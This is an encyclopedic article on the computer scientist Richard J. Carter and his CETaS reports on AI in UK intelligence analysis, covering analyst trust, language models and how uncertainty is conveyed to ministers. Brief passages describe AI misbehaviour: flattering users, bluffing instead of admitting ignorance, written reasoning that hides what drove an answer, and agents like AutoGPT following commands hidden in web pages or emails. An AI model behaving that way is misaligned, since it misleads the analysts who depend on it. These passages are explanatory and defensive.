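# Richard J. Carter: Career and Work on AI in National Security at CETaS

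## Education, earlier career and posts at CETaS

Richard J. Carter is a British computer scientist who advises government and industry on emerging technologies and strategic change. He runs Tulpa Ltd, a small software company in Gloucester. He has co-written three publications on artificial intelligence in intelligence work for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a policy research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The first, from December 2022, is about what analysts need before they can trust machine learning. The second, from July 2023, is an article on large language models. The third, from April 2024, is a longer report on how analysts should present ministers and senior officials with findings that rest partly on AI.

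CETaS aims to inform UK security policy through interdisciplinary research on emerging technology. It publishes research reports, such as those of 2022 and 2024, and shorter pieces of "expert analysis", such as the 2023 article. It works close to government. The Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO), which produces intelligence assessments for the UK government, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned the report *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024). The Turing's Defence and Security Programme supported the research. According to the report, the views in it are its authors' and not necessarily the institute's.

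Most of Carter's CETaS work concerns all-source analysis, which combines secret and open information into an assessment for decision-makers. An analyst might compare an intercepted message with satellite images and local press reports. The evidence is usually incomplete. According to Hughes and colleagues, the analyst adds professional judgement to it, points out the gaps and makes clear how uncertain the conclusions are. In the UK, the intelligence agencies collect the information and bodies such as the JIO assess it. A minister may then have to decide whether to authorise military action based on the assessment, so poorly expressed uncertainty can matter a good deal.

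Human-machine teaming means dividing a task between people and software in a way that lets the people judge when to rely on the software. In defence circles, the term can also mean a person operating alongside a semi-autonomous vehicle, and usage has not settled. *Battlefield Applications for HMT* (2023), a paper from the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, applies the term to both vehicles and AI agents with no physical form. It recommends that the US Department of Defense widen its definitions to include decision-support software. Carter's publications for CETaS are about this kind of software and do not cover robots.

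A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce and analyse language. The models behind ChatGPT are the best-known examples.

### Education and earlier career

Most public information about Carter's life before CETaS comes from the one-paragraph author note at the end of the 2024 report. According to the note, he has a bachelor's degree in computer science, a master's in nanotechnology, an MBA, a PhD in complexity science and a postgraduate certificate in law. Complexity science is the study of systems in which many simple parts interact to produce patterns not found in any single part. The note gives no dates and omits the names of his universities, his employers in defence and the video games he worked on.

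Carter's doctorate is very likely from the University of Bristol, which awarded a PhD to a Rich Carter in January 2019 for *Pathways to Autopoiesis*, a thesis supervised by the chemist Stephen Mann. A year earlier, a Richard J. Carter at the Bristol Centre for Complexity Sciences had published a paper on the same subject with Mann and Karoline Wiesner. The match is inferred from the middle initial, the field and the CETaS note's use of the name "Rich".

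Autopoiesis is the theory that living things differ from dead matter in that they continually produce and maintain themselves. In *Emergence and dynamics of self-producing information niches*, Carter, Wiesner and Mann (2018) studied how this kind of self-production might begin before genes existed. They simulated a grid of 90,000 sites, each holding one of 15 types of very simple automaton, a rule that takes in a 0 or a 1 and outputs a 0 or a 1. At every step, the program picked a site at random. With a set probability, it placed a random automaton from outside the grid there. Otherwise, it chained two of the site's neighbours so that the output of one became the input of the other, and if the chain made a working rule, that rule took over the site. Because new automata replaced old ones, any type that the others did not keep producing would eventually die out.

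Over runs of up to ten million steps, the populations settled into a small number of steady states, which the paper calls information niches. In the more structured ones, groups of automata kept producing each other. The settings were then disturbed to see what would survive, and some of the damage was permanent. One niche formed when the automata moved about freely and nothing came in from outside. When the movement was stopped, one type died out and the population dropped into a simpler niche. Restoring the movement did not bring the first niche back, because only new arrivals from outside could have supplied the lost type. Shannon entropy, which measures in bits how much information it takes to specify a distribution, fell from 3.1 bits in the first niche to 2 in the simpler one.

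The thesis stops short of calling these niches autopoietic because researchers still disagree about the criteria. It is basic science for people who study the origin of life and build artificial cells, and it has no obvious bearing on intelligence work. If it is Carter's, he earned his doctorate about twenty years into his career.

By April 2024 Carter had worked for 25 years, mostly in the UK's defence and security sector, with breaks in the video games industry and academia. He produced video games that won awards and a nomination from BAFTA, the British film, television and games academy, and co-founded what the note describes as the UK's first national nanotechnology centre, at the University of Newcastle. He is a Fellow of the British Computer Society and of the Royal Society of Arts, and a Chartered IT Professional.

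Companies House also lists Dr Richard Jon Carter as a director of Mayhill Management Consultancy Limited from 27 May 2010, with the same month of birth and correspondence address as the director of Tulpa. The company's name suggests advisory work, but the entry doesn't mention any clients or projects. The company has since been dissolved.

### Tulpa Ltd

Carter is the founder and chief executive of Tulpa, which the 2024 author note describes as a human-machine teaming company. Tulpa dates from 14 February 2022, about ten months before his first CETaS report. Companies House's *Company Overview for Tulpa Ltd* lists him as a director from that day and Dr Richard Porter as a second director from 20 December 2022. Both are also people with significant control, the UK legal term for someone who typically holds more than a quarter of a company's shares or votes.

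According to Endole's *Tulpa Ltd*, a profile compiled from company filings, Tulpa had ten employees in the year to March 2025, up from six the year before, and net assets of about £1.28 million. At the start of 2026, the company was still active and Carter was still a director.

It is less clear what Tulpa makes. The main public description is Cheltenham Chamber's *The Lines Group deliver a branding and website project*, an undated piece by the agency that designed Tulpa's logo. The agency describes a "wisdom model" that combines behavioural science with machine learning to capture experts' knowledge and encode it in software. It says this produces AI agents whose actions people can inspect and explain, for use where mistakes could have serious consequences, as in cyber security. The piece is marketing copy and contains no technical detail or test results, but it shows that the company was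 selling explainable AI, which is also a recurring concern in Carter's publications.

Carter therefore had a commercial interest in human-machine teaming while he was writing about it for CETaS. The author note in the 2024 report discloses the company and its business, and none of the report's six recommendations names a supplier.

### Posts at CETaS

Carter's work with CETaS goes back at least to the December 2022 report. The earliest dated job title for him is Senior Research Consultant at CETaS, in the byline of *Large language models and intelligence analysis* (2024), by C and Carter, a guest blog published by the trade association techUK on 23 January 2024. The blog has the same title as the CETaS article of July 2023. In the April 2024 report, he is Senior Visiting Fellow and Strategy Advisor.

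He may have changed posts between January and April, or techUK may have reprinted an older title. The public record does not show which, nor does it show when he first joined CETaS or whether he holds a post there now. The fellowship seems to be for people whose main job is elsewhere. Carter was running Tulpa at the time, and the other Senior Visiting Fellow who co-wrote the 2024 report was a diplomat working for the Foreign Office.

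### Co-authors

Carter is the second-named co-author of all three publications, so their arguments and recommendations cannot be attributed to him alone.

Alexander Babuta is the only person who co-wrote both long reports with Carter, in 2022 and 2024. By the 2024 report, Babuta was Director of CETaS and Director of National Security and Policy at the Turing. Before that, he led work on AI futures at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body, and was a research fellow at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank. He has a doctorate in policing, crime and security from the University of West London and chairs the data ethics committee of Essex Police.

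Babuta was already working on the subject before the first CETaS report. In April 2020 he, Ardi Janjeva and Marion Oswald published a RUSI review of AI in UK national security. As Hughes and colleagues summarise it, the review gave priority to three uses of AI in intelligence analysis: processing language, sound and images, for example by translating speech or identifying a speaker; filtering the material that agencies gather in bulk; and analysing behaviour to learn about individual people. The review called these systems "augmented intelligence", a term that, like "human-machine teaming", implies that a human analyst stays involved.

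Megan Hughes, the first-named author of the 2024 report, was then a research associate at CETaS, where she studied how AI affects intelligence methods and the wider information environment. She had come from the defence and security group at RAND Europe, a policy research organisation, and her research has informed policy at the Home Office, the Ministry of Defence and the European Commission. Amy Harland was the diplomat among the four authors, with more than 20 years' experience in national security and geopolitics. She had served in the Middle East and East Africa, and her most recent posting was as political counsellor at the British embassy in Tel Aviv. By 2024 she was working on the Foreign Office's digital transformation and was particularly interested in how government adopts AI.

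Carter, an outside adviser, wrote the 2023 article with Adam C, whose surname appears in print only as an initial. Adam C was Chief Data Scientist at GCHQ, an agency that might use the models the article discusses, when techUK published its version.

Anna Knack was the first-named author of the 2022 report. DGI's *Anna Knack*, a speaker page for a February 2026 conference in London, lists her as a Senior Research Associate at the Turing and Lead Researcher at CETaS, in charge of the institute's research on defence AI policy. Her subjects include human-machine teaming, AI in intelligence analysis, cyber defence and AI assurance (testing and documentation meant to show that a system is fit for a stated use).

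## Trust in machine learning and the first language models, 2022 to 2023

### The 2022 report on human-machine teaming

Carter's 2022 report with Knack and Babuta, *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis*, came out within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. It examines what analysts need before they can trust machine learning, software that learns from examples how to sort or rank data. UKAuthority, a news site on public-sector technology, describes the method only as consultations with stakeholders and does not give the number of participants.

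Knack, Carter and Babuta thought machine learning could help analysts most by triaging large volumes of data, so that people read the important items first. But how an analyst handles a model's output depends heavily on the setting, and whoever installs the software needs to know how analysts work. They also found that technical explanations of these systems were mostly mathematical. One common technique, SHAP, scores each input by how far it pushed the result up or down. A data scientist can use the scores to find a fault in the model, but an analyst deciding whether to act on a flagged message may find it more useful to know how often such flags have been right.

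Knack told UKAuthority that the difficulty was giving users the right amount of technical information to keep their trust at an appropriate level. Users can trust a model too much or too little. Suppose a model screens 100,000 messages, of which 100 matter. It flags 90 of those 100, along with 1% of the rest, which is 999 messages. It has sorted 99% of the messages correctly, but only about one in twelve of the flagged messages matters. An analyst who knows only the 99% figure will trust each flag far too much. Another may give up on the tool after eleven false alarms, even though it has cut the reading by almost 99% and missed only a tenth of the important messages. Analysts need to know both how many flags are false and how many important messages the model misses. Both rates may change if new messages differ from those in the training data.

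The recommendations follow from this. Data scientists, analysts and oversight bodies should get explanations suited to their expertise. Developers should build machine learning into analysts' existing tools from the start, and analysts should help prototype and test both the models and their interfaces. Agencies should standardise the language they use for machine learning. Without agreed terms, someone could reasonably call the model in the example above either 99% or 8% accurate. Agencies should also offer data science to analysts as a support service, so that someone is available to interpret odd results.

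The last recommendation is to plan for the whole system around the model, including existing policies and legal authorisations. UK agencies need a warrant to keep and examine bulk personal datasets, for instance, so a team that wants to train a model on one may have to settle a legal question before starting technical work.

*A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (2022), a journal article from the same month, gives some independent support for involving analysts early. It found that end users' trust in an AI system is affected by their involvement in its development and by how other people, such as its developers and those who use its outputs, deal with it. Better performance figures on a screen are therefore unlikely to be enough to earn analysts' trust.

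### Language models as junior analysts

The 2022 advice works best for a model with one fixed task, because someone can count its mistakes, but ChatGPT had no fixed task. In July 2023 Carter and Adam C of GCHQ published *Large Language Models and Intelligence Analysis*, which techUK reissued in January 2024. They noted that the new chatbots were erratic. A chatbot might solve a logic problem or fail it depending on the wording, or refuse a question on moral grounds and then answer a more obscure version of it.

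They had three security concerns. One was prompt hacking, or tricking a model into giving false or malicious results through the text it receives. They gave AutoGPT as an example of how this could get worse. The program chained prompts together to carry out complex tasks, using GPT-4 for reasoning and GPT-3.5 for writing, and it could search the web and read sites by itself. Tricking a program like this may lead it to take a harmful action, rather than just give a bad answer as a chatbot would.

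Another concern was data security. People were typing confidential material into public chatbots, and developers might have trained models on sensitive information that they should not have used. Even a harmless-looking question from an intelligence agency may reveal the subject of an investigation. The remaining concern was disinformation. Generative AI helped states and criminal groups run campaigns and let much less skilled people run damaging ones too. C and Carter ranked this alongside hacking as a national security problem and worried about how democratic institutions would cope with large numbers of realistic fakes.

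If agencies could manage these risks, the authors saw five uses for the models:

- **Office work:** finishing sentences, proofreading emails and doing repetitive tasks.
- **Software and cyber security:** writing code. GCHQ was already encouraging its cyber security analysts to look for vulnerabilities in code written by language models.
- **Intelligence reports:** helping with early drafts.
- **Knowledge search:** extracting facts from huge collections of text, following how they change over time and identifying the most influential people and organisations.
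- **Text analytics:** summarising material and letting the analyst ask follow-up questions or request another summary on a narrower theme.

C and Carter did not expect anyone to trust a model to write a finished report for the foreseeable future. In the article's best-known phrase, they compared a model to an "extremely junior analyst" whose drafts need supervision and heavy revision. They were more hopeful about knowledge search, which they thought could make a major difference.

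The press coverage left out this distinction. In *AI Spy*, published by Wavell Room, Kenneth Payne, who teaches international relations at King's College London, quoted *The Telegraph* as reporting that chatbots were only good enough to replace "extremely junior" analysts. Payne thought the article itself "far too conservative". He quoted its list of office tasks, called them dull and administrative, and argued that language models could be much more valuable to spies by reading people.

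He cited three studies without naming them. In one, GPT-4 did very well on false-belief tests. In a typical test, someone puts an object in a drawer and leaves the room, and another person moves it. The reader must say where the first person will look, which requires separating that person's mistaken belief from the facts. In another study, models inferred the emotions of characters in short fictional scenes better than many human participants did. In the third, anxiety-inducing words in a prompt made a model's later decisions more racist and ageist.

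Later research supports Payne on the models' basic theory-of-mind ability. In *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans*, James Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or beat them at recognising false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but did worse at spotting a faux pas. There were also early signs that the skill could be brittle. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Tomer Ullman (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When he made the bag transparent, the model still predicted that a person looking at it would think it contained chocolate.

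These tests are very different from intelligence work. A short story supplies every fact the reader needs, and the experimenter knows the right answer, whereas an analyst may have only a few intercepted messages from which to judge a foreign official who may be hiding his intentions. The anxiety study is also odd evidence in favour of using the models. Payne took it as a sign of something humanlike, but it means that alarming source material could bias a model's assessment, which is a good reason for an agency to be careful.

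The two sides disagreed partly because they had different work in mind. As Payne pointed out in Wavell Room, GCHQ looks for patterns in more data than any human could read. The Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) deals with people and wants to know what they think and how to influence or deceive them. They also disagreed about the models themselves. C and Carter hoped for future models that would understand the context of information instead of merely predicting the next word. Payne did not think chatbots were conscious, but he argued that predicting language had already given them some sort of model of the world. On his view, a model could both predict the next word and understand context, and the test results are easier to explain if he was right.

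### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

C and Carter concluded that "the current generation" of language models, those of 2023, would not realise the technology's potential for intelligence work. They named three qualities that would have to improve before the models could enter everyday use. Helpfulness meant following the user's instructions. Honesty meant not giving convincing but false answers, which a user who knows less than the model may accept. Harmlessness meant avoiding biased or toxic output, as well as errors that lead a user to do something damaging.

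The three terms come from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Amanda Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2021) proposed them in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* as a simple, memorable description of what people want from an AI assistant. They wrote that an honest assistant should get facts right, express the right amount of uncertainty, and be accurate about its own abilities and knowledge.

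Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) then used the terms in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, which describes a forerunner of ChatGPT. They found honesty hard to measure because it means comparing what a model says with what it believes, which they had no way to look up. They measured truthfulness instead, for example by counting how often a model made things up when summarising a text. Their new model did this in 21% of cases, and GPT-3 in 41%. C and Carter used "honesty" to mean much the same thing as truthfulness. This suits an analyst, because a false statement misleads them whatever the reason for it.

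Models had improved on all three counts by 2025, though unevenly. They followed ordinary instructions so well that excessive agreeableness was now a problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered users and endorsed their views too readily. The company partly blamed training on users' thumbs-up ratings. Such a tool would be dangerous for an analyst who already favours one theory.

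Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual tests encourage bluffing. A guess sometimes earns a point and "I don't know" never does, so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess. In a comparison OpenAI published of two of its small models on difficult factual questions, the older one, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly but only 26% wrongly, because it declined to answer the rest. An analyst would be much better off with the newer model, even though it would rank second on correct answers alone.

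### Sources, live updating and reasoning

Besides meeting the three tests, C and Carter wanted a model to let analysts ask what facts it had learned, why it treated them as true and what evidence there was for and against them. A language model stores what it learns as billions of numbers and normally cannot trace a statement back to a particular document. Without a source, an analyst can't tell a well-founded claim from a rumour. In August 2023, a government official similarly told Hughes and colleagues that models would have to cite sources accurately so that analysts could check them.

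Chatbots now commonly search for documents, read them and link to them in their answers. Readers can use the links to check the answers, and still need to do so. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers. The result is relevant to analysts because news is similar to the open-source material they use, although it applies to that year's consumer products.

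Getting a trustworthy account of how a model reached its conclusion has been harder. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which resembles the explanation that C and Carter asked for, but this reasoning can leave out what led to the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into questions and picked out the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time, so an analyst who read the reasoning would usually have missed the hint's effect. Work on explanation for analysts continues, and in late 2025 the University of Warwick announced a research consortium to build explainable AI that recommends which data people should review first and which new data to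 acquire.

C and Carter also wanted models that could be updated live. Training takes a long time and fixes a model's knowledge when it ends, which is a serious defect in a crisis that changes by the hour. They saw promise in smaller models trained further on material chosen for a particular community. Web search has since solved most of the problem for public chatbots by letting an unchanged model read new pages as needed. An intelligence agency can't copy this directly, because it keeps its classified networks apart from the internet and may not want an outside company to see its searches. It can use the same method on its own documents, but it has to build and maintain the system itself.

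The last major requirement in the paper was complex reasoning over many steps and different kinds of data, such as text and images. The paper suggested that this might take a neurosymbolic design, which joins a neural network to a system of explicit symbols and rules. Neural networks are good at finding patterns in messy data, but people can't easily follow how they reach a result. A symbolic system needs tidier input, but a person can inspect each step. An analyst might, for example, use a network to pick out names and meetings from thousands of messages, and a rule-based program to work out who could have been in a given city on a given day.

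Mathematics is a good test of whether such hybrids are necessary. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems that combined neural networks with formal logic, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. A year later a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini language model solved five of the six while working entirely in ordinary language, and models have become much stronger at mathematics since then. Complex reasoning therefore did not depend on a hybrid design, though C and Carter had suspected it might. Their other reason for wanting a hybrid, that people can inspect the logic, still holds, and a symbolic program remains a very good way to check proofs written by language models.

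Resistance to tampering, which C and Carter thought especially important in national security, has improved the least. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so an attacker can hide a command in a web page or an email and the model may follow it. The National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to prevent this completely. It advised them to limit the damage a manipulated model could do. For an agency whose analysts read material written by its adversaries, that means restricting what a model can open, send or change. C and Carter had expected safeguards to be costly and wanted agencies to weigh the cost against the benefits.

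## AI in intelligence for senior decision-makers, from 2024

Carter's third CETaS publication, from April 2024, is about the people who read analysts' work, whereas the first two were about analysts and their software. Hughes and colleagues call these readers "strategic decision-makers", by which they mean ministers and senior officials with a material say in a major national security decision. The JIO and GCHQ had asked how analysts should present "AI-enriched" intelligence to these readers. The term covers insights derived wholly or partly from machine learning or generative AI.

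The UK has got this kind of communication badly wrong before. In 2004 Lord Butler's review found that several key judgements in the run-up to the Iraq war had not reflected the limits of the intelligence behind them. In response, the government created a Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) to set standards for its analysts. Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry added in 2016 that decision-makers must understand how robust the evidence is. Both lessons are harder to apply when some evidence comes from a model whose workings neither the analyst nor the minister can follow.

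### An invented election case

The research ran from June 2023 to January 2024. The team reviewed the literature, consulted a few outside experts, and held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials from various departments and agencies talked through a made-up crisis.

The scenario was about election security. The officials discussed assessments supposedly based on a machine-learning classifier, software that sorts items into categories. The researchers had invented the classifier and its outputs, keeping the outputs technically plausible, and looked at what the officials wanted to know before they would act.

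According to Hughes and colleagues, the officials examined the AI findings much more closely than is typical for other sources. All of them were uneasy about models that nobody could interpret, and they asked for corroboration from sources that a person could check. They were more willing to believe that AI had detected an event than that it had identified the cause. They would have used its findings to open an investigation or decide what to collect next, but would not have taken high-stakes action without other evidence.

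This was a sensible place to draw the line. A classifier might detect that certain accounts post the same messages at the same times, but that pattern may not show who runs the accounts or why.

Technical knowledge varied widely among the 16 participants. Those who had it led the conversation, and the others dropped out of parts of the discussion. One official admitted to knowing very little about AI and said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." Participants thought it essential to have a technical expert in the room.

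With sixteen participants and one scenario, the study can show what sort of questions officials ask, but not how common each reaction is across government. The stakes and the AI system were imaginary, so participants had no real track record to examine. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that participants knew they were being observed and may have behaved differently as a result. For instance, they may have asked for more evidence than they would in a real crisis. The report describes no comparison group that received the same findings from a human source, so it is hard to tell how much of the participants' caution was about AI rather than the case.

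The project left out attacks on AI systems and suggested them as a topic for later research. That is a significant gap in an election case, because a hostile state has a strong motive to fool the classifier. C and Carter had stressed the danger of tampering a year earlier.

### The risk of leaving AI out

The report finds that an agency can break its own professional standards by not using AI. One of those standards is that assessments should be comprehensive, which the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) define as based on all available and relevant information. Agencies now hold far more data than people can read. Hughes and colleagues argue that if a tool can be shown to find things analysts would otherwise miss, refusing to use it means ignoring relevant information, and one interviewee warned of "intelligence failure".

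Because of that "if", leaving the tool out counts as a lapse only once someone has shown that it adds something. The standard also covers sources, not tools, so the argument assumes that material nobody has time to read is still "available". That seems reasonable, but under the same document analysts must footnote the main evidence for each judgement, and an opaque model makes this harder. An agency that uses a model could therefore meet one standard and fall short of another.

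Hughes and colleagues also found that AI adds to the uncertainty already in intelligence work. A model's output is a probability, and it can be very inaccurate if the training data were incomplete or skewed. Performance also declines as the world changes from what the training data reflected, which a study cited in the report found in 91% of cases. When one model's output feeds another, errors can build up in ways that are hard to trace.

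A biased model can generate evidence that seems to support its bias. Suppose it mostly flags accounts that post in one language. Analysts then collect more material in that language, the next version trains on it, and the model's confidence rises. The report compares a related problem to repeatedly searching the same haystack while ignoring the rest of the field.

People also introduce errors. A minister who first reads an AI-based warning of an imminent attack may still feel that the threat is high after human analysts have judged it lower, a bias psychologists call anchoring. Checking everything by hand is not an easy solution, because it could use up the time the software saves. Hughes and colleagues cite a US estimate that AI support could save an all-source analyst more than 45 days a year.

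### From error rates to one rating

A minister cannot read a page of error statistics before every decision, so someone has to simplify them. Hughes and colleagues call their method "dimensionality reduction", a term borrowed from data science, and it works in four steps:

1. The analyst starts with several technical measures and details of where the model and its training data came from. The measures include precision, the share of flagged items that really are what the model is looking for, and recall, the share of all such items that it finds. Both depend on the threshold, or how sure the model must be before it flags something.
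2. The analyst reduces these to two things: the model's accuracy and its historic consistency.
3. The analyst combines the two into a single "statistical confidence" rating. The text gives no formula for this, which leaves it to professional judgement.
4. The rating helps the analyst choose the words of the final assessment.

Those words come from two existing frameworks set out in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The Probability Yardstick has seven terms for how likely something is, from "remote chance" (up to about 5%) to "almost certain" (about 95% or more). The Analytical Confidence Rating (high, moderate or low) describes how solid the basis for that judgement is. It depends on the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is. An analyst can therefore call an event "highly likely" and still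 have low confidence in the judgement.

The method could go wrong at the second step. Like the message-screening model described earlier, a classifier can be very accurate and still raise mostly false alarms. An example with numbers invented for this report shows how this could distort the wording of an assessment. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 social media accounts belong to a hostile state. A classifier catches 90% of the hostile accounts and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

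| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

The classifier labels 94,950 accounts correctly, so its accuracy is about 95%. But only 900 of the 5,850 flagged accounts, or about 15%, are hostile. An analyst who mistook the accuracy for the chance that a flagged account was hostile would write "almost certain", when the correct term on the Yardstick is "highly unlikely".

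Historic consistency would not expose the mistake. If the classifier performed in the same way every month, its record would look excellent.

The share of hostile accounts matters as much as the quality of the classifier. If 10,000 of the 100,000 accounts were hostile, the same classifier would flag 9,000 of them and 4,500 harmless ones. About 67% of the flagged accounts would then be hostile, which is "likely" on the Yardstick, although the classifier's accuracy would hardly have changed. The analyst therefore needs an estimate of how common hostile accounts are in this election, and cannot get it from the classifier's good record in the last one.

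The example also supports the officials' demand for corroboration. If a second source with the same error rates checked the 5,850 accounts flagged in the original case, it would also flag 810 of the hostile accounts and about 248 of the harmless ones. Among the accounts flagged by both sources, the hostile share would be about 77%, up from 15%. This works only if the two sources make their mistakes independently. A second model trained on the same data might repeat the first one's errors and add almost nothing, so a different kind of source is more useful.

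Under the report's approach, analysts should see precision and recall before they simplify anything, and they are responsible for taking error rates into account. A competent analyst would spot the 15%. The report may also use "accuracy" in the everyday sense. The danger is greater for people later in the process who receive only the two simplified measures, because they cannot work out the precision from them. It would be safer to include the precision for the case in hand at every stage, up to the final judgement.

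### The recommendations

Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations. The first was for PHIA to issue guidance that would give analysts standard terms for the limits of AI and tell them when to mention that they had used it. Readers need to know if the main judgement depends on the model being right, but a mention might be clutter if a model only helped to check a source. Most of the people consulted thought that the final product would usually need to say only that AI had been used. A long description of a tool can lead readers to give it too much weight, which is one reason to keep the mention short.

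The authors also wanted technical detail in layers. Anyone should be able to understand the assessment itself, and readers with more expertise could ask for an annex on the system's performance and limits. This would have suited the mixed group in the exercise. But the people most likely to misread a 95% accuracy figure are the least likely to ask for the annex, so in the example above, the main text would have to include the fact that only about one flagged account in six or seven is hostile.

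Two recommendations are about training. The UK Intelligence Assessment Academy would find out what analysts needed to learn, and ministers, senior officials and their staff would be offered basic briefings on AI and how agencies test it. One interviewee thought that a report had "gone wrong" if it required any skill of its reader. The authors, however, concluded that leaders need some technical grounding, citing evidence to the Covid-19 Inquiry that Boris Johnson had struggled with statistics and graphs as prime minister.

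The report proposed short, optional expert briefings immediately before high-stakes meetings. The JIO and the National Security Secretariat would organise them and draw on the government's chief scientific advisers. The report suggested that the briefings might become unnecessary as decision-makers got used to AI. Dropping them would be a mistake if familiarity made people less careful without making them better at reading the evidence.

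The last and most demanding proposal was a formal accreditation programme. In 2024 the government had no agreed minimum technical standards for the AI systems it used. Under the proposal, every system for intelligence analysis would have to meet a baseline for robustness, security and transparency, and come with a record of its known biases. Each agency would then use an accredited process to test whether a system suited a specific problem. Both levels are necessary because, in the classifier example, a central body could check the 90% and 5% error figures, but only people who knew the election could judge whether a flag meant a 15% or a 67% chance of hostility.

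### The government's response

The UK government's public response was a news story of 23 April 2024, *AI will be key to future national security decision making*. Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister, promised to "carefully consider the findings" but did not formally accept any of the recommendations. According to the story, work had already begun through the Generative AI Framework, a general guide for government staff. In their foreword to the report, the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee and the director of GCHQ called it "groundbreaking" but made no specific commitments. A new government took office less than three months later.

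There is no clear public sign that the government has since adopted the proposals. In March 2025 it published the guidance on uncertainty and the analytical standards described above. Neither document mentions AI, although the uncertainty guidance would have been a natural place for the new terms that Hughes and colleagues wanted. PHIA does not appear to have published separate guidance on AI.

This is only weak evidence of inaction, because the agencies could have adopted classified guidance or an internal accreditation scheme. In November 2026, the campaign group Privacy International published *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, which found that intelligence agencies use AI almost entirely in secret. The group's researchers had to piece together what UK agencies do from leaked documents, procurement requests and public statements.

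### Later research on uncertainty

Research since 2024 supports much of the report's approach but raises doubts about combining everything into one rating. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) reviews what is known about how people use a model's statements of uncertainty. Dreslin and Baweja work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and were still preparing an interview study with analysts when they wrote the paper.

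One experiment in their review, by Dhami and colleagues (2025), compared verbal and visual expressions of probability in intelligence analysis. Analysts responded slightly better to words but were inconsistent with every format. This gives some support for using the Yardstick rather than a chart or colour scale. It also means that two analysts may react differently to the same statement, even if the rating behind it is careful.

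Dreslin and Baweja also reported that people benefit more from learning why a system is uncertain than from learning only that it is. Some uncertainty comes from randomness that no further information would remove, and some comes from gaps in what the model has learned, which more data might fill. A minister deciding whether to act now or wait for more intelligence needs to know which kind it is, and a single rating cannot show this. For AI, the written statement that accompanies the UK's confidence rating may therefore be more useful than the rating itself, because it is meant to give the source of the remaining uncertainty and, where appropriate, how to reduce it.

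The review also contains a warning about accreditation. In interviews with expert decision-makers, Bedué and Fritzsche (2022) found that certification raised novices' trust in AI but could lower experts' trust if it looked like superficial marketing. Accreditation alone would therefore reassure the officials who knew least about AI. To persuade those who knew more, the programme would need to publish its test results, at least inside government.

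The June 2026 essay *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* largely agrees with Hughes and colleagues on training but is more specific. It proposes that analysts learn to ask what questions a tool can answer, whether its training data resemble the case at hand, and whether its output is a description, a prediction, a classification or a causal claim, since each needs different checks. The officials in the exercise had made a similar distinction when they trusted AI more on events than on causes.

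The essay expresses more suspicion of experts. It argues that analysts should not hand over responsibility to the specialists who build and run AI tools, because some have a financial or professional interest in making the tools seem impressive and many have only narrow technical training. Hughes and colleagues relied heavily on expert briefings, though they proposed drawing the experts from government scientific advisers. A briefing is most useful to people who know enough to challenge it, so the optional training for decision-makers looks more important than its place in the list suggests.

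The central question was also still open in the United States. Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University wrote in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026) that analysts must constantly evaluate how intelligence was produced and how reliable it is. An undated article in The Cipher Brief, *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*, lists how much confidence to place in machine-generated insights among the practical problems analysts now face.

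CETaS then turned to forecasting with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank. In their joint report, *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) found that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical crises. They recommended treating model outputs as data points for analysts to compare, not as finished intelligence, which fits what the 16 officials had wanted. They also noted that such crises are rare and the data on them patchy. This complicates the 2024 method, because a model that predicts coups or invasions may have too short a record to judge its historic consistency.

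Carter was not an author of that report. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* appears to be his most recent public work on the subject, as no later publication or talk is easy to find.
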